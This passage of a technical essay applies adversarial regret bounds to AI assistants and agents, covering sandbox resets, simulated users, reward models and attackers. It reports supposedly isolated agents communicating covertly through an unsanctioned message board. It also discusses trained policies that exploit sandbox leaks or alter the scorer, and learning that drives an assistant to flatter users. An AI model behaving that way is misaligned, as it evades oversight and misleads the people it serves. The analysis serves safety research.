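Many chats may have very little effect on later ones. A person who gets a mediocre recipe, for example, returns much as before. Treating each of these chats as a separate episode is a reasonable approximation, and a developer can test it by randomising by user, as for mixing. I expect the approximation to be weakest for people who consult the assistant daily about their work or health.

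An assistant that remembers its user violates the first assumption, since its notes are part of the next session's starting state. The developer could instead treat the user's whole history with the assistant as one episode, which starts with a new user and no notes. The reset assumption then nearly holds, as long as users don't influence one another. But if a ten-year history has 36,500 turns of 500 tokens each, ln S is about 210 million, and the full-information bound requires 84 billion users, about ten times the world's population.

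A short list of versions removes that obstacle, but the final score still arrives only after years. Luan and colleagues cite a bound by Zimmert and Seldin in which delays add a term of order √(D ln N), where N is the number of versions and D is the total delay in rounds. If each user's episode lasts one year and users arrive at a steady rate, this term is √(ln N / Y) per user after Y years, however many users there are. With ten versions and a constant of 1, it falls to 0.1 after 230 years. An adversary can change which version is best before the results of year-long episodes show it. If users' reactions are stable, one year of randomised comparison may be enough, but the developer is then relying on that stability rather than on the adversarial theorem.

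An agent in a live workspace has no reset, because each task starts among the files, accounts, scheduled jobs and messages that earlier tasks left behind. Treating each task as an episode lets the developer count rounds, but it doesn't make the tasks start from the same state.

The reset assumption is most plausible for a sandboxed agent, but a wipe clears only the places the developer thought of. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary with the same title that the agents ran in separate sandboxes.

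In the episodic model, such a board is part of the state that resets do not clear. An agent that reads it starts its run from a state that depends on what other agents have written, and agents that run at the same time change one another's dynamics. The 1,200 runs are therefore not independent episodes. At worst they form one long episode, so K = 1, and a bound that needs K to be large gives no useful guarantee.

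### Engineering a reset

The obvious reply is that this was a failure of one setup and that developers can build better ones. They probably can, and unlike the mixing time of a user's beliefs, a sandbox is something the developer designs. The theorem shows what the design has to guarantee:

- Every file, account, credential and cached result that a run can write disappears or returns to its earlier content.
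- No run can write to a place that another run reads, including runs at the same time.
- The choice of the next task doesn't depend on how earlier runs went. A training schedule that repeats failed tasks breaks this rule even if the sandbox is perfect.
- No run can alter the scorer or the records it uses, since this would change the losses of later runs.

The guarantee can be approximate. Suppose that, whatever policies ran before, the probability of any event in an episode's starting state differs by at most ε from what the developer intended. As with an approximate state, this raises the true policy regret per episode by at most 2ε times the range. If the developer allows a total regret of 0.1 of the range per episode and reserves half of that for learning, ε has to stay below 2.5%.

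The bound ε is hard to verify because it must hold whatever policies ran before. A developer can test for leaks by instructing some runs to leave a marker and checking whether later runs find it. Finding a marker proves that a channel exists, but finding none is evidence only about the agents tested. Training produces new policies, and one that gains from a leak has an incentive to keep using it, so an ε measured on last month's agents may be too low for this month's. Mixing assumptions present the same difficulty, since they too must hold under every policy the learner might adopt. Resetting more of the surroundings, as with the wiped datacentre in the debate safety case, leaves fewer channels to check.

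A complete reset also erases the agent's work. A patch is useful only if somebody merges it, and the next task then starts in a repository that contains it. The developer can freeze the repository for training and evaluation, but then the regret bound covers only the frozen tasks, not the deployed product. Alternatively, the developer can allow merges and count each patch's later effects in the loss of the episode that produced it, for instance by having reviewers estimate the damage it will do. This makes the episodes formally separate, but if reviewers underestimate the later damage by 0.1 of the loss range, the learner can have 0.1 more regret per task than the bound allows, however long it trains.

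## Unknown dynamics and partial feedback

Mixing and resets limit how long an action's effects last, but a learner also has to know what those effects are. MDP-E and O-REPS take them from the transition probabilities, which they use in three calculations:

- The Q-value of an action includes an average over the next states. In an episode, the learner calculates Q-values from the last step backwards and needs the transition probabilities at every step.
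- O-REPS projects onto the set of feasible occupancy measures, and the transition probabilities are the coefficients in the equations that define this set.
- Under bandit feedback, O-REPS divides observed losses by visit probabilities, which depend on the dynamics as well as on the policy.

Rosenberg and Mansour remark that a learner that knows the dynamics doesn't need to observe its own trajectories, because it can calculate its performance from the losses, its policy and the dynamics. If the dynamics are unknown but fixed, the learner can learn about them only from its trajectories.

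### Learning the dynamics from counts

The standard method comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*. It adapts O-REPS in four steps, with K episodes, S states in total and A actions:

1. Count visits. For each state and action, the learner counts its visits and how often each next state followed. The observed share p of a next state is the estimate of its probability.
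2. Put a margin around each estimate. After n visits the margin is 2√(pL/(n − 1)) + 14L/(3(n − 1)), where L = ln(KSA/δ). All transition probabilities within the margins remain plausible and together form the confidence set. The true ones are in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The learner updates the set whenever one of its counts has doubled.
3. Choose a policy and a model of the dynamics together. The O-REPS update now ranges over the occupancy measures of every model in the confidence set. Each measure lists the probabilities of state, action and next state, so it determines both a policy and a model. The learner follows the policy.
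4. Estimate the losses. The learner divides the loss of a visited pair by the highest visit probability that any plausible model gives, plus a small constant.

Suppose the developer of the assistant that gives candid or agreeable answers in sessions of three plans 100,000 sessions with δ = 0.01. A user who checks claims keeps checking with probability 0.8 after a candid answer and 0.4 after an agreeable one. If the observed shares match these values, every probability from 0 to 1 is still plausible after 100 candid first answers. After 1,000 first answers of each kind, the plausible range is 0.59 to 1 for candid answers and 0.14 to 0.66 for agreeable ones, so candour may still make no difference. After 10,000 of each, the ranges are 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.34 to 0.46, so candour raises the probability by at least 0.29. The developer now knows that a candid first answer followed by agreeable ones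 makes up for its immediate loss, which requires a rise of more than 0.14.

The method is optimistic in steps 3 and 4, which makes the learner explore. For example, suppose the current policy flips a coin for each answer. At the second answer, the chance that the user has stopped checking and gets a candid answer is 0.2. If this chance is 0.3 under some plausible model, the learner divides the observed loss by 0.3, and its estimate of the true loss, 0.7, averages about 0.47. This state-action pair looks better than it is, so the learner visits it more often, and the extra visits narrow the confidence set.

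The proof splits regret into four sums. The first is the gap between the states that the learner's chosen model predicts and the states that the policy visits. The second and third are the errors in the loss estimates, one for the learner's policy and one for the comparator. The last is the ordinary regret of the O-REPS update on the estimated losses. The gap and the learner's estimation error dominate, and both shrink only as fast as the confidence set.

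### What each missing piece costs

The first algorithm for unknown dynamics and adversarial losses, from 2012, had regret HSA√K under full information, where H is the number of steps per episode. (All rates here omit constants and logarithms.) Rosenberg and Mansour lowered this to HS√(AK) in 2019. That year they also extended their method to bandit feedback, but its regret was of order K^(3/4) because they divided losses by the learner's own estimate of the visit probability, which can be too high or too low. Jin and colleagues instead divided by an upper bound on that probability and got regret HS√(AK), the same as under full information.

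Later work has superseded these results, at least in how regret grows with the number of states. The lower bound is H√(SAK), which left a gap of a factor of √S. Tiapkin and colleagues (dated 2024 or 2025 in later papers) closed it for full information, but with a higher power of H. Schlisselberg and colleagues reduced that power in 2026, and their bound is within a factor of √H of the lower bound. For bandit feedback, the gap remained for six years, until Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) obtained H^(5/2)√(SAK) in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*.

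They trace the extra √S to the use of old data. Past episodes come from earlier policies, which may rarely have visited the states that the current policy visits, so the confidence set is wide where the learner needs precise estimates. Their algorithm instead evaluates a policy on later episodes. If a policy visits a state-action pair with probability q, the first visit takes 1/q episodes on average, so counting episodes estimates 1/q without a model of the dynamics. Because the learner changes its policy in the meantime, it corrects the count by randomly discarding episodes, depending on how likely the old and new policies were to take the actions in them. The transition probabilities cancel out of this comparison. The algorithm makes no estimate for pairs that would take too long to reach, and compensates for the error with an exploration bonus.

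In effect, the algorithm delays its own feedback, and the same analysis covers real delays. If the delays of all episodes sum to D, the extra regret is of order H³√D. With a constant delay of d episodes, the extra regret is smaller than the main term as long as d is below SA/H.

The table gives the best known rate for each combination. The last column is the number of episodes until average regret falls to a tenth of the loss range, for 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 steps. That column omits constants and logarithms, so its first two numbers are lower than the 2,500 and 1.2 million that Zimin and Neu's full bounds give.

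| Dynamics | Feedback | Regret | Lower bound | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Full information | H√K (Zimin and Neu) | H√K | 100 |
| Known | Bandit | √(HSAK) (Zimin and Neu) | √(HSAK) | 50,000 |
| Unknown | Full information | H^(3/2)√(SAK) (Schlisselberg and colleagues) | H√(SAK) | 20 million |
| Unknown | Bandit | HS√(AK) (Jin and colleagues) | H√(SAK) | 1 billion |
| Unknown | Bandit | H^(5/2)√(SAK) (Kulkarni and colleagues) | H√(SAK) | 8 billion |

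The newest bandit bound is worse than the older one in this example, because it is better only if S exceeds H³, which is 8,000 here. A delay of up to about 500 episodes would add less than the main term for the same problem.

The lower bound for unknown dynamics is the same under both kinds of feedback because seeing every loss doesn't help a learner find out where an action leads. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) models a service in which each user is one episode with a personal reward function. The learner sees the entire reward function after each episode, but it sees next states only along the path it took.

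Counting fails completely for transcripts, because they practically never repeat. Nearly every count is zero or one, and the margins never narrow.

### Linear MDPs

A linear MDP replaces counts with features. It assumes a known function φ that turns each state and action into a list of d numbers, such that

- the probability of each next state s′ is φ(s, a) · ψ(s′), where ψ(s′) is an unknown but fixed list of d weights, and
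- the loss in episode k is φ(s, a) · θₖ, where the weights θₖ may change arbitrarily between episodes.

The expected value of any function V of the next state is then φ(s, a) · Σ ψ(s′)V(s′), which is again linear in the features. The Q-values of every policy are therefore linear in the features too, so the learner has to estimate d weights per step instead of a number for every state and action.

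The candid/agreeable example is a linear MDP with three features: a constant 1, whether the user checks claims (x), and whether the answer is candid (y). The chance that the user checks at the next step is 0.4x + 0.4y, and the loss is 0.6 − 0.5x + 0.1y. Even with a thousand kinds of user who differed only in their scores on these features, three weights would still be enough.

Progress under bandit feedback was slow. The first algorithm without a simulator or assumptions about exploration, in 2021, had regret of order K^(14/15). Later algorithms reached K^(8/9) and K^(6/7) in 2023 and K^(3/4) in 2024. Another 2024 algorithm reached √K, but its running time grows with the number of policies, which is exponentially large. Ignoring all other factors, bringing average regret down to 0.1 takes 10¹⁵ episodes at the rate K^(14/15), 10,000 at K^(3/4) and 100 at √K. In 2026 two groups independently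 reached √K with efficient algorithms. Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs only the total loss of each episode, while Kulkarni and colleagues' needs the loss of every step but has a smaller bound, d³H⁴√K.

The other factors are still large. With ten features and 20 steps, the bound of Kulkarni and colleagues reaches 0.1 of the loss range after about 6 × 10¹⁵ episodes. The best known lower bound, dH^(3/2)√K, reaches that level after about 200,000 episodes, so a better algorithm may exist.

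### A language model as the feature map

The theorems assume that φ is known. For an assistant, φ would have to turn a transcript and a reply into numbers whose fixed weighted sums give the probability of every possible user message. A language model computes thousands of numbers from the same text in its internal layers, so a developer might use one of these layers as φ.

Linear MDPs need the next word's probabilities to be linear in the features φ, but a language model's last layer determines the logarithms of those probabilities linearly, up to a constant. The features also have to reflect whatever the transcript leaves out, such as whether the user has stopped checking claims. And φ must not change, so the developer would need a frozen copy of the model, separate from the one in training. The losses are less of a problem, since a model that scores answers often computes the score as a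 weighted sum of its last layer, and He's version of the linear MDP allows separate features for rewards and transitions.

Testing the assumption would require an experiment on users. The developer would randomly vary the reply at the same points in real conversations and record several outcomes, such as whether the user objects, leaves or comes back the next day. If the assumption holds, a weighted sum of the frozen layer's activations, fitted on some of these replies, should predict the outcomes of replies from a version of the assistant not used in the fit. Such a sum should also predict outcomes that the developer did not choose in advance, because the assumption covers every function of the next state.

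The predictions would have to be very accurate in the worst case, because errors add up over the conversation. If the predicted probabilities of the possible next user turns are off by a total of 0.01 each time, regret in a 20-turn conversation can be higher by almost 0.1 of the loss range. For a yes/no outcome, that means each probability is off by half a percentage point. Errors that don't affect later losses do no harm, so a real deployment could tolerate more.

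A layer with 4,000 numbers would also make learning slow. With 20-turn conversations, learning would take 32 billion episodes even at the rate of the lower bound, and more than 10³¹ under the bound of Kulkarni and colleagues. A developer would first have to compress the layer to a few features, and each feature left out makes the linear assumption less plausible.

### Who knows how a user will respond

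The developer of a sandboxed agent doesn't need a table of transition probabilities, because a copy of the sandbox shows what any command does. The literature on linear MDPs calls this a simulator, and having one makes learning much easier. The paper that proved the K^(14/15) regret bound also proved a K^(2/3) bound with a simulator, and in 2023 the bounds were K^(8/9) without a simulator and √K with one.

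Nobody can copy a user, so the obvious substitute is a language model that simulates one. Many benchmarks already use simulated users, and several studies from 2026 compare them with real ones.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) makes the relevant comparison for the candid/agreeable choice. Huang took 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Five language models wrote the user's next message from the same conversation, and another model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back.

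| Who writes the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The last column matters most to a learner, since Q-values depend on how the next state differs between actions. In the assistant example, a simulator that raises the rate of user checks by the same amount after every answer would not change the ranking of the answers. But if the answer had no effect on the simulated user, candour would appear to have no benefit, and a learner trained on that simulator would flatter users.

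Luna reacts instead to whether the assistant's position is correct, pushing back in 16% to 21% of cases when it is and in 49% to 58% when it is wrong. Real users' rates change much less, from 19% to 24% after challenges and from 7% to 12% after endorsements. An assistant trained against Luna would therefore learn to expect users to catch its mistakes, which real users mostly don't do.

GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the simulators, judged pushback, and a test on other data suggests that it finds less than half of all disagreement. Some of Luna's messages restate the request ("I meant ...") instead of objecting. If half of these count as pushback, Luna's difference is about 9 points, compared with about 14 for real users by the same rule. The Claude models ran on only 200 conversations. Still, Luna's rate after an endorsement is 19 points too high, far outside the margin of half a point.

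Simulated users also stay interested when real users would not. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At three points in each sampled conversation, a language model continued in the customer's place, and another model rated how close the customer was to buying, from 0 to 4. Simulated customers closely matched the real ones who eventually bought, with a bias of 0.09, but were too interested when the real customer never bought, with a bias of 0.40. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut the average bias to a fifth but hardly changed the difference in bias between buyers and non-buyers, because simulated buyers lost interest too.

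This error is hard to correct with a constant because it depends on whether the customer will eventually buy, a state that nobody observes at the time.

Over whole tasks, simulator errors make agents look better than they are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators give all the details at once and rarely get angry. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

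*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on the simulator. Simulators underestimated the agent on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and they were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

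*SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants over several turns. The disagreement is partly about what the simulator is for. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four models, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulations recovered the overall ranking of the models, but they predicted individual judgements poorly and their conversations developed differently from the real ones.

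A ranking is enough for a developer who only chooses from a short list of versions. But a simulator that underestimates agents on hard tasks can still put the wrong version first if the versions differ mainly on those tasks. Calculating Q-values is more demanding, because the simulator must react correctly to every reply, including replies that no deployed version has given. None of these experiments follows users for months, so they can't show whether simulated users stop checking over time, as real ones might.

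### Reward models as full-information feedback

A developer can object that bandit feedback is not a serious limit, because a reward model can score any answer. A reward model learns from people's ratings or comparisons to predict how they would rate an answer. After a conversation, the developer can use it to score a thousand unsent replies, which is close to full information.

This is largely right if a reply has no later effects. In a chat without memory, the reward model turns each prompt into a round of the experts problem, and the remaining error is the difference between its scores and the true losses. That error does harm only if it favours some answers over others. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest how large such errors can be in automatic scores. People judged that 70.6% of the interactions the benchmark's automatic check had marked as failures were successes, and that 33%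 of those it had passed were failures or only partial successes.

If replies do have later effects, the reward model scores the wrong quantity. In the candid/agreeable example, Hedge learned to flatter from the immediate losses, so even a perfect model of those losses would not prevent the flattery.

There are signs of the same problem in real models. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ratings from 1,500 people, 530 of whom later returned to compare the models blind. These participants preferred the fine-tuned versions to the original. The fine-tuned versions were also more sycophantic and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. People rate such behaviour highly in short conversations, but it may harm them in the long run, which the experiment did not measure.

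A developer could instead train the reward model on later consequences, such as how often the user catches a planted mistake over the following month. Its score would then estimate a Q-value, but the developer would lose most of the advantage of full information, because consequences can be observed only for answers that somebody received. The data is therefore bandit feedback again, and scores for all other answers depend on how well the reward model generalises. If the assistant always agrees with users, for example, there is no data on the consequences of candour. The Q-values also depend on the policy that followed each answer, so the reward model has to be updated as the assistant changes, even though the consequences take a month to observe.

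Simulated users could supply the missing consequences within minutes, but their errors would carry over into the Q-values. In Chen's data, 45% of real customers considered the offer after a sales pitch, compared with 75% of simulated ones. A reward model trained on the simulated reactions would overvalue the pitch, and a sales agent trained on that model's scores would pitch to customers who are about to leave.

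## Dynamics that change: users, attackers and tools

A simulator fitted to last year's users is useful only if this year's users react in the same way. The theorems so far allow the losses to change arbitrarily but assume that the dynamics of the whole environment stay fixed. In a deployment, the dynamics change as users get used to a new model, vendors update the tools that agents call, and attackers rewrite a web page once the old text stops working.

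### Why the proofs need fixed dynamics

In the example of the assistant that remembers its user, suppose that each candid answer raises the chance that the user checks the next answer by 0.4 for the first 5,000 answers and by 0.2 after that. If the assistant is always candid, the user spends two-thirds of the time in state G before the change and one-third after it, so the same policy has a different stationary distribution in each period.

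The proof for MDP-E sums the regret in each state over time, then weights the sum by the share of time the comparator spends in that state. This works only if the share is constant. Suppose the learner's regret in state G is 0.1 per step for the first 5,000 steps and −0.1 per step for the next 5,000, so the experts algorithm in G has zero regret overall. If the comparator spends 2/3 of its time in G during the first half and 1/3 during the second, G still contributes 5,000 × 0.1 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 167, to the total regret. An adversary that controls the dynamics can cause this deliberately by sending the comparator to each state when the learner does badly there.

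O-REPS fails for a similar reason. Its comparator is a single point in a fixed polytope of occupancy measures. When the dynamics change, the equations that define the polytope change too, and the same policy corresponds to a different point.

Estimates based on visit counts can also fail when the dynamics change. If the chance that a user keeps checking after a candid answer falls from 0.8 to 0.6 halfway through 10,000 observations, the estimate is 0.7, with a plausible range of about 0.64 to 0.76 that contains neither the old value nor the new one.

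### If the learner sees the dynamics afterwards

*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* lets an oblivious adversary choose new dynamics at every step, along with the losses. The learner sees both at the end of the step. Every model of the dynamics that the adversary may choose has to mix uniformly, with the same τ. This is the algorithm with a list of N policies that seldom changes its choice, and it works as follows:

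1. Give each policy a weight of 1.
2. After each step, calculate the expected loss that each policy would have had at that step if it had run from the start, under the dynamics that actually occurred. Multiply the policy's weight by (1 − η)^loss, where η = √(ln N / T).
3. Keep the current policy with probability (1 − η)^loss, using its own loss at that step. Otherwise draw a policy with probability proportional to the weights.

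With a thousand policies and a million steps, η is about 0.0026, so after a loss of 0.367 the learner has about a one in a thousand chance of drawing a new policy. The learner still follows each policy at each step with exactly the same probability as under Hedge, so the rare switching adds little loss.

The proof never mentions a stationary distribution. It compares the policies on their own paths, which depend on the adversary's choices but not on the learner's, so this part is an experts problem with regret of at most 4√(T ln N) + ln N. The rest is lag. After a switch, the learner's state distribution and the one on the new policy's own path move under the same dynamics, so the lag fades as fast as it does with fixed dynamics, whichever model the adversary picked. The total is the same as in the earlier bound for short lists:

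(4 + 2τ²)√(T ln N) + ln N.

This bound has no term for how much the dynamics change. In the assistant example, suppose the effect of a candid answer jumps arbitrarily between 0 and 0.4 from one answer to the next. The slowest policy still has τ ≈ 4.48, so the guarantee for the four deterministic policies is the same as with fixed dynamics. With the tighter estimate of lag, that guarantee is about 0.11 per answer over 10,000 answers.

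The drawbacks are the computation and information required. The learner has to update a state distribution for each of the N policies at every step, which takes about 10¹¹ operations for 1,000 policies and 10,000 states. Competing with every deterministic policy requires Aˢ experts and adds a factor of √S to the regret bound, both of which MDP-E avoided. The preprint describes finding an efficient algorithm for the general case as an open problem. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) reports that the published version showed no polynomial-time algorithm can have sublinear regret when the dynamics are fully adversarial, even if the learner sees everything.

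For a few versions, the computation is manageable, but the developer needs to know the loss each version would have had if it had been deployed from the start. The developer can estimate this by permanently assigning a group of users to each version. If each group has 10,000 users, its average loss will be within about 0.01 of what the average would have been if everyone had used that version, however users' habits changed in the meantime. This works only if the groups don't influence one another and every version exists at the start. Continued training keeps producing new versions, and a version trained in June has no users who have had it since January.

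### If the learner sees only its own path

Without the dynamics, the problem becomes far harder. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that the regret over K episodes of H steps can be as large as the smaller of √(2ᴴK) and K. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, also found that it must grow exponentially with H. The proof by Tian and colleagues uses a kind of combination lock, of which Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour give a simple version:

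- At every step there are two states, one good and one bad. Chance decides anew at each step of each episode which is which, and the learner can't tell.
- One secret sequence of H actions is correct. A correct action in the good state leads to the next good state. Any wrong action leads to the bad state, and the learner stays in bad states until the episode ends.
- A learner that ends in the good state has a slightly lower chance of a loss.

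The learner sees its state at each step, but the state labels are random, so they don't reveal whether its actions so far have been correct. Only the final loss is informative, and it depends on the whole sequence of actions. With two actions per step and 20 steps, the learner faces a bandit problem with 2²⁰ options, about a million. Exploring more to learn the dynamics doesn't help, because the dynamics keep changing.

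*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures regret against policies that can use the history of the episode as well as the current state, and proves that the best policy has to use that history. If the dynamics are fixed, the current state is enough. But if a vendor sometimes runs the old version of a tool and sometimes the new one, an agent that saw the new error format at step 2 may know how the tool will behave at step 15, even if the state at step 15 doesn't reveal the version. Comparing against these policies raises the lowest achievable regret to the order of √((SA)ᴴK).

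The table shows what this means for episodes of 20 steps, with two states per step and two actions. S is the number of states per step. The last column gives the number of episodes until average regret falls to a tenth of the range of an episode's total loss, omitting constants and logarithms. The first three rows come from Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, and the last from Wang and colleagues.

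| What the learner sees | Comparator | Regret | Range of total loss | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses and the dynamics | Best rule based on the current state | √(H³SK ln A) | 0 to H | 2,800 |
| Losses on its path, and the dynamics | Best rule based on the current state | √(H³SAK) to √(H³S²AK) | 0 to H | 8,000 to 16,000 |
| Only its path | Best rule based on the current state | √(AᴴSK) | 0 to 1 | 210 million |
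| Only its path | Best rule based on the history | √((SA)ᴴK) | 0 to 1 | 110 trillion |

The jump comes between the second and third rows, where the learner stops seeing the dynamics. Seeing only some of the losses makes much less difference. Sandboxes help here because a developer who records the exact tools, files and web pages of each run can replay it with different actions and learn its dynamics afterwards. The computation remains hard, since the algorithms for the first two rows keep a weight for every deterministic policy, and even this toy problem has about 1.1 trillion such policies.

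A more practical approach is to compare against fewer alternatives. The exponential growth arises because the comparator may be any of the million action sequences. A developer who picks one of ten versions for each whole task has only ten options, and the adversary may set each version's score by changing the losses, the tools or the web pages. The earlier estimate of about 9,200 tasks still holds, as long as every task starts from a clean copy and the adversary doesn't react to the choice of version. The dynamics can then change arbitrarily between tasks without invalidating the guarantee relative to an aligned model, if that model is one of the ten.

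### Rare changes and slow drift

A learner can do better than the lock suggests if the dynamics change only a little. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) measure the total change, which they call corruption, against a fixed base model. The change at each step is the sum of the absolute differences between the actual next-state probabilities and the base model's, for the state and action where that sum is largest. It is at most 2. The corruption C is the total over all steps and episodes, for the base model that makes this total smallest. Their algorithm's regret is of order √K + C, however the losses change.

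Suppose a tool behaves completely differently in 1% of episodes because of an outage. With 20 steps per episode, C is at most 0.4 per episode on average, or 2% of the loss range. Now suppose instead that the chance of a user checking after a candid answer drifts slowly from 0.8 to 0.6 over the whole deployment. The best base model has 0.7, and the average distance from it is 0.05 for each of the two next states, or 0.1 per step. C is then 2 per episode, or 10% of the loss range, and more data doesn't reduce it. Under this measure, the slow drift is worse than the outage, even though it changes little from one day to the next.

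These figures omit constant factors, which are large. The algorithm estimates the dynamics from counts and widens the margin around each estimate by 64C/n after n visits. Over 100,000 episodes, the outage gives a C of up to 40,000, so even a state and action that occur in every episode have a margin of 25.6. An estimated probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the learner never rules out any value. The algorithm also corrects its loss estimates, because it may underestimate how often the true dynamics lead to a state. It lowers the estimates for rarely visited states a limited number of times, enough to cover the total corruption, without knowing which episodes changed. A second version of the algorithm doesn't need to know C.

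Restarting is simpler when changes happen on known dates. If a vendor updates a tool M − 1 times and nothing else changes, the developer can start a new learner after each update. A regret bound of c√K without updates then becomes c√(MK) over all M periods. With monthly updates, a year's bound is about 3.5 times as large as without them. This regret is measured against the best policy for each month, which is a stronger comparator than the best single policy for the year.

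### A few adversarial steps

The corruption bound is useless if one step in every episode is adversarial, because C then grows in proportion to K. Yet an environment may be stable except at a few weak points. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour give the example of a vulnerable router in a network. They assume the dynamics are arbitrary at Λ of the H steps and fixed at the others.

Their method splits the occupancy measure into a part that the adversary controls and a part that it doesn't. A condition c lists what happened at each adversarial step so far: the state, the action and the next state. The conditioned occupancy measure μ(s, a, c) is the probability that the policy arrives at s, takes a and has met condition c, supposing that the adversarial steps do lead where c says. It depends only on the policy and the fixed dynamics. If ϱₖ(c) is the probability that the adversarial steps lead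 there in episode k, then

qₖ(s, a) = Σ μ(s, a, c) ϱₖ(c), with the sum over all conditions.

Suppose a session has three answers, the user starts in G (checking the answers), and the user's reaction to the first answer can vary arbitrarily between episodes. With an always-candid assistant, the user is in G at the third answer with probability 0.8 if they were in G at the second, and 0.4 otherwise, in every episode. If the user stays in G after the first answer with probability 0.8 in one episode and 0.2 in another, the probability that they are in G at the third answer is 0.72 in the first episode and 0.48 in the second.

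The expected loss of an episode is linear in μ, with ϱₖ(c)ℓₖ(s, a) as the loss of each entry. Arbitrary dynamics at a few steps have become arbitrary losses, which O-REPS can handle. The learner runs an O-REPS update on the set of conditioned measures and estimates the fixed dynamics from counts. Its regret is of order

HSᴧ√(KSAᴧ⁺¹) + H²S√(AK),

where the second term is the price of learning the fixed dynamics. For the toy problem with 20 steps, the second term alone requires about 320,000 episodes. One adversarial step raises that very little, since the first term needs only 3,200. With three such steps it needs about 200,000, with five 13 million, and with ten 430 billion.

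Adversarial steps take fewer episodes to learn when they are consecutive, because the state after one is the state before the next. Ten in a row need fewer than a billion episodes. The toy problem therefore suggests that an agent should read all its untrusted material in one block instead of spreading it over the run. The learner doesn't need to know which steps are adversarial. It can run a copy of the algorithm for every possible choice and learn which copy to trust, which makes the regret grow like K^(2/3).

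### Adversaries that react

An oblivious adversary may change both the losses and the dynamics, but it must choose them without seeing what the learner does. Dinh and colleagues keep the dynamics fixed and let the adversary choose losses in response to the learner's past policies. In general, no algorithm can then guarantee sublinear policy regret, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari found for problems without states. Dinh and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that the adversary is itself a learner with low external regret, that it gains what the learner loses, and that the process mixes.

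Let v be the average loss when both sides play as well as possible. A low-regret attacker does about as well as its best fixed attack, so any fixed policy loses at least about v per step against it. MDP-E does about as well as the best fixed policy against the attacks that occur, so it loses at most about v per step. Its policy regret is therefore of order √(T ln L) + τ²√(T ln A), where L is the number of attacks available. The number of attacks matters little, since a thousand of them add about 0.0026 per step over a million steps. But if v is high, the learner can have low regret even though most attacks succeed.

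*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers adversaries whose response depends only on the learner's last m policies, so the response settles after m episodes with the same policy. Suppose a new version fails 1% of the time until attackers find its weaknesses, which takes two weeks, and 8% of the time afterwards. The old version fails 5% of the time against attackers who know it well. A one-week trial would favour the new version, but a two-month trial would favour the old one. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* obtains √T policy regret if the adversary responds consistently enough, but for longer memories the bound also depends on the smallest positive probability of visiting a state.

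Another option is to replace the comparator with the minimax value, the best result that a policy can secure against the worst opponent, as Tian and colleagues do. Their algorithm has regret of order H²(SAK²)^(1/3), regardless of how many actions opponents have. For the toy problem, this means about 32 million episodes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improves the bound to H√(S³AK), but its algorithm is not computationally efficient. In its model, each action has a set of possible outcome distributions, and nature may pick any of them, even in response to the learner. One example is a household robot that can predict objects well but can only narrow down how people will behave.

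Such a guarantee can be weak. If the learner can assume only that a candid answer raises the chance of checking by between 0 and 0.4, the worst case is no increase. Constant flattery, with an average loss of 0.6, is then the best secure policy, even if candour would in fact give 0.367. Appel and Kosoy's result can give a stronger guarantee, since the learner competes with the best value among all the models that hold true. If the effect always stays above 0.3 and the list of candidate models includes this restriction, the guaranteed average loss approaches 0.45.

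### Users, web pages, tools and other agents

| Source of change | Pattern | Most useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Users getting used to a model | Slow drift, partly in response to the model | Keep versions for long stretches, or keep permanent groups |
| Updated tools | Sudden change, often on a known date | Restart learning, or freeze the tool |
| Web pages that attackers can edit | A few steps, or every step | Limit when the agent reads them |
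| Other AI agents | Every step, with reactions | Treat the group as one learner |

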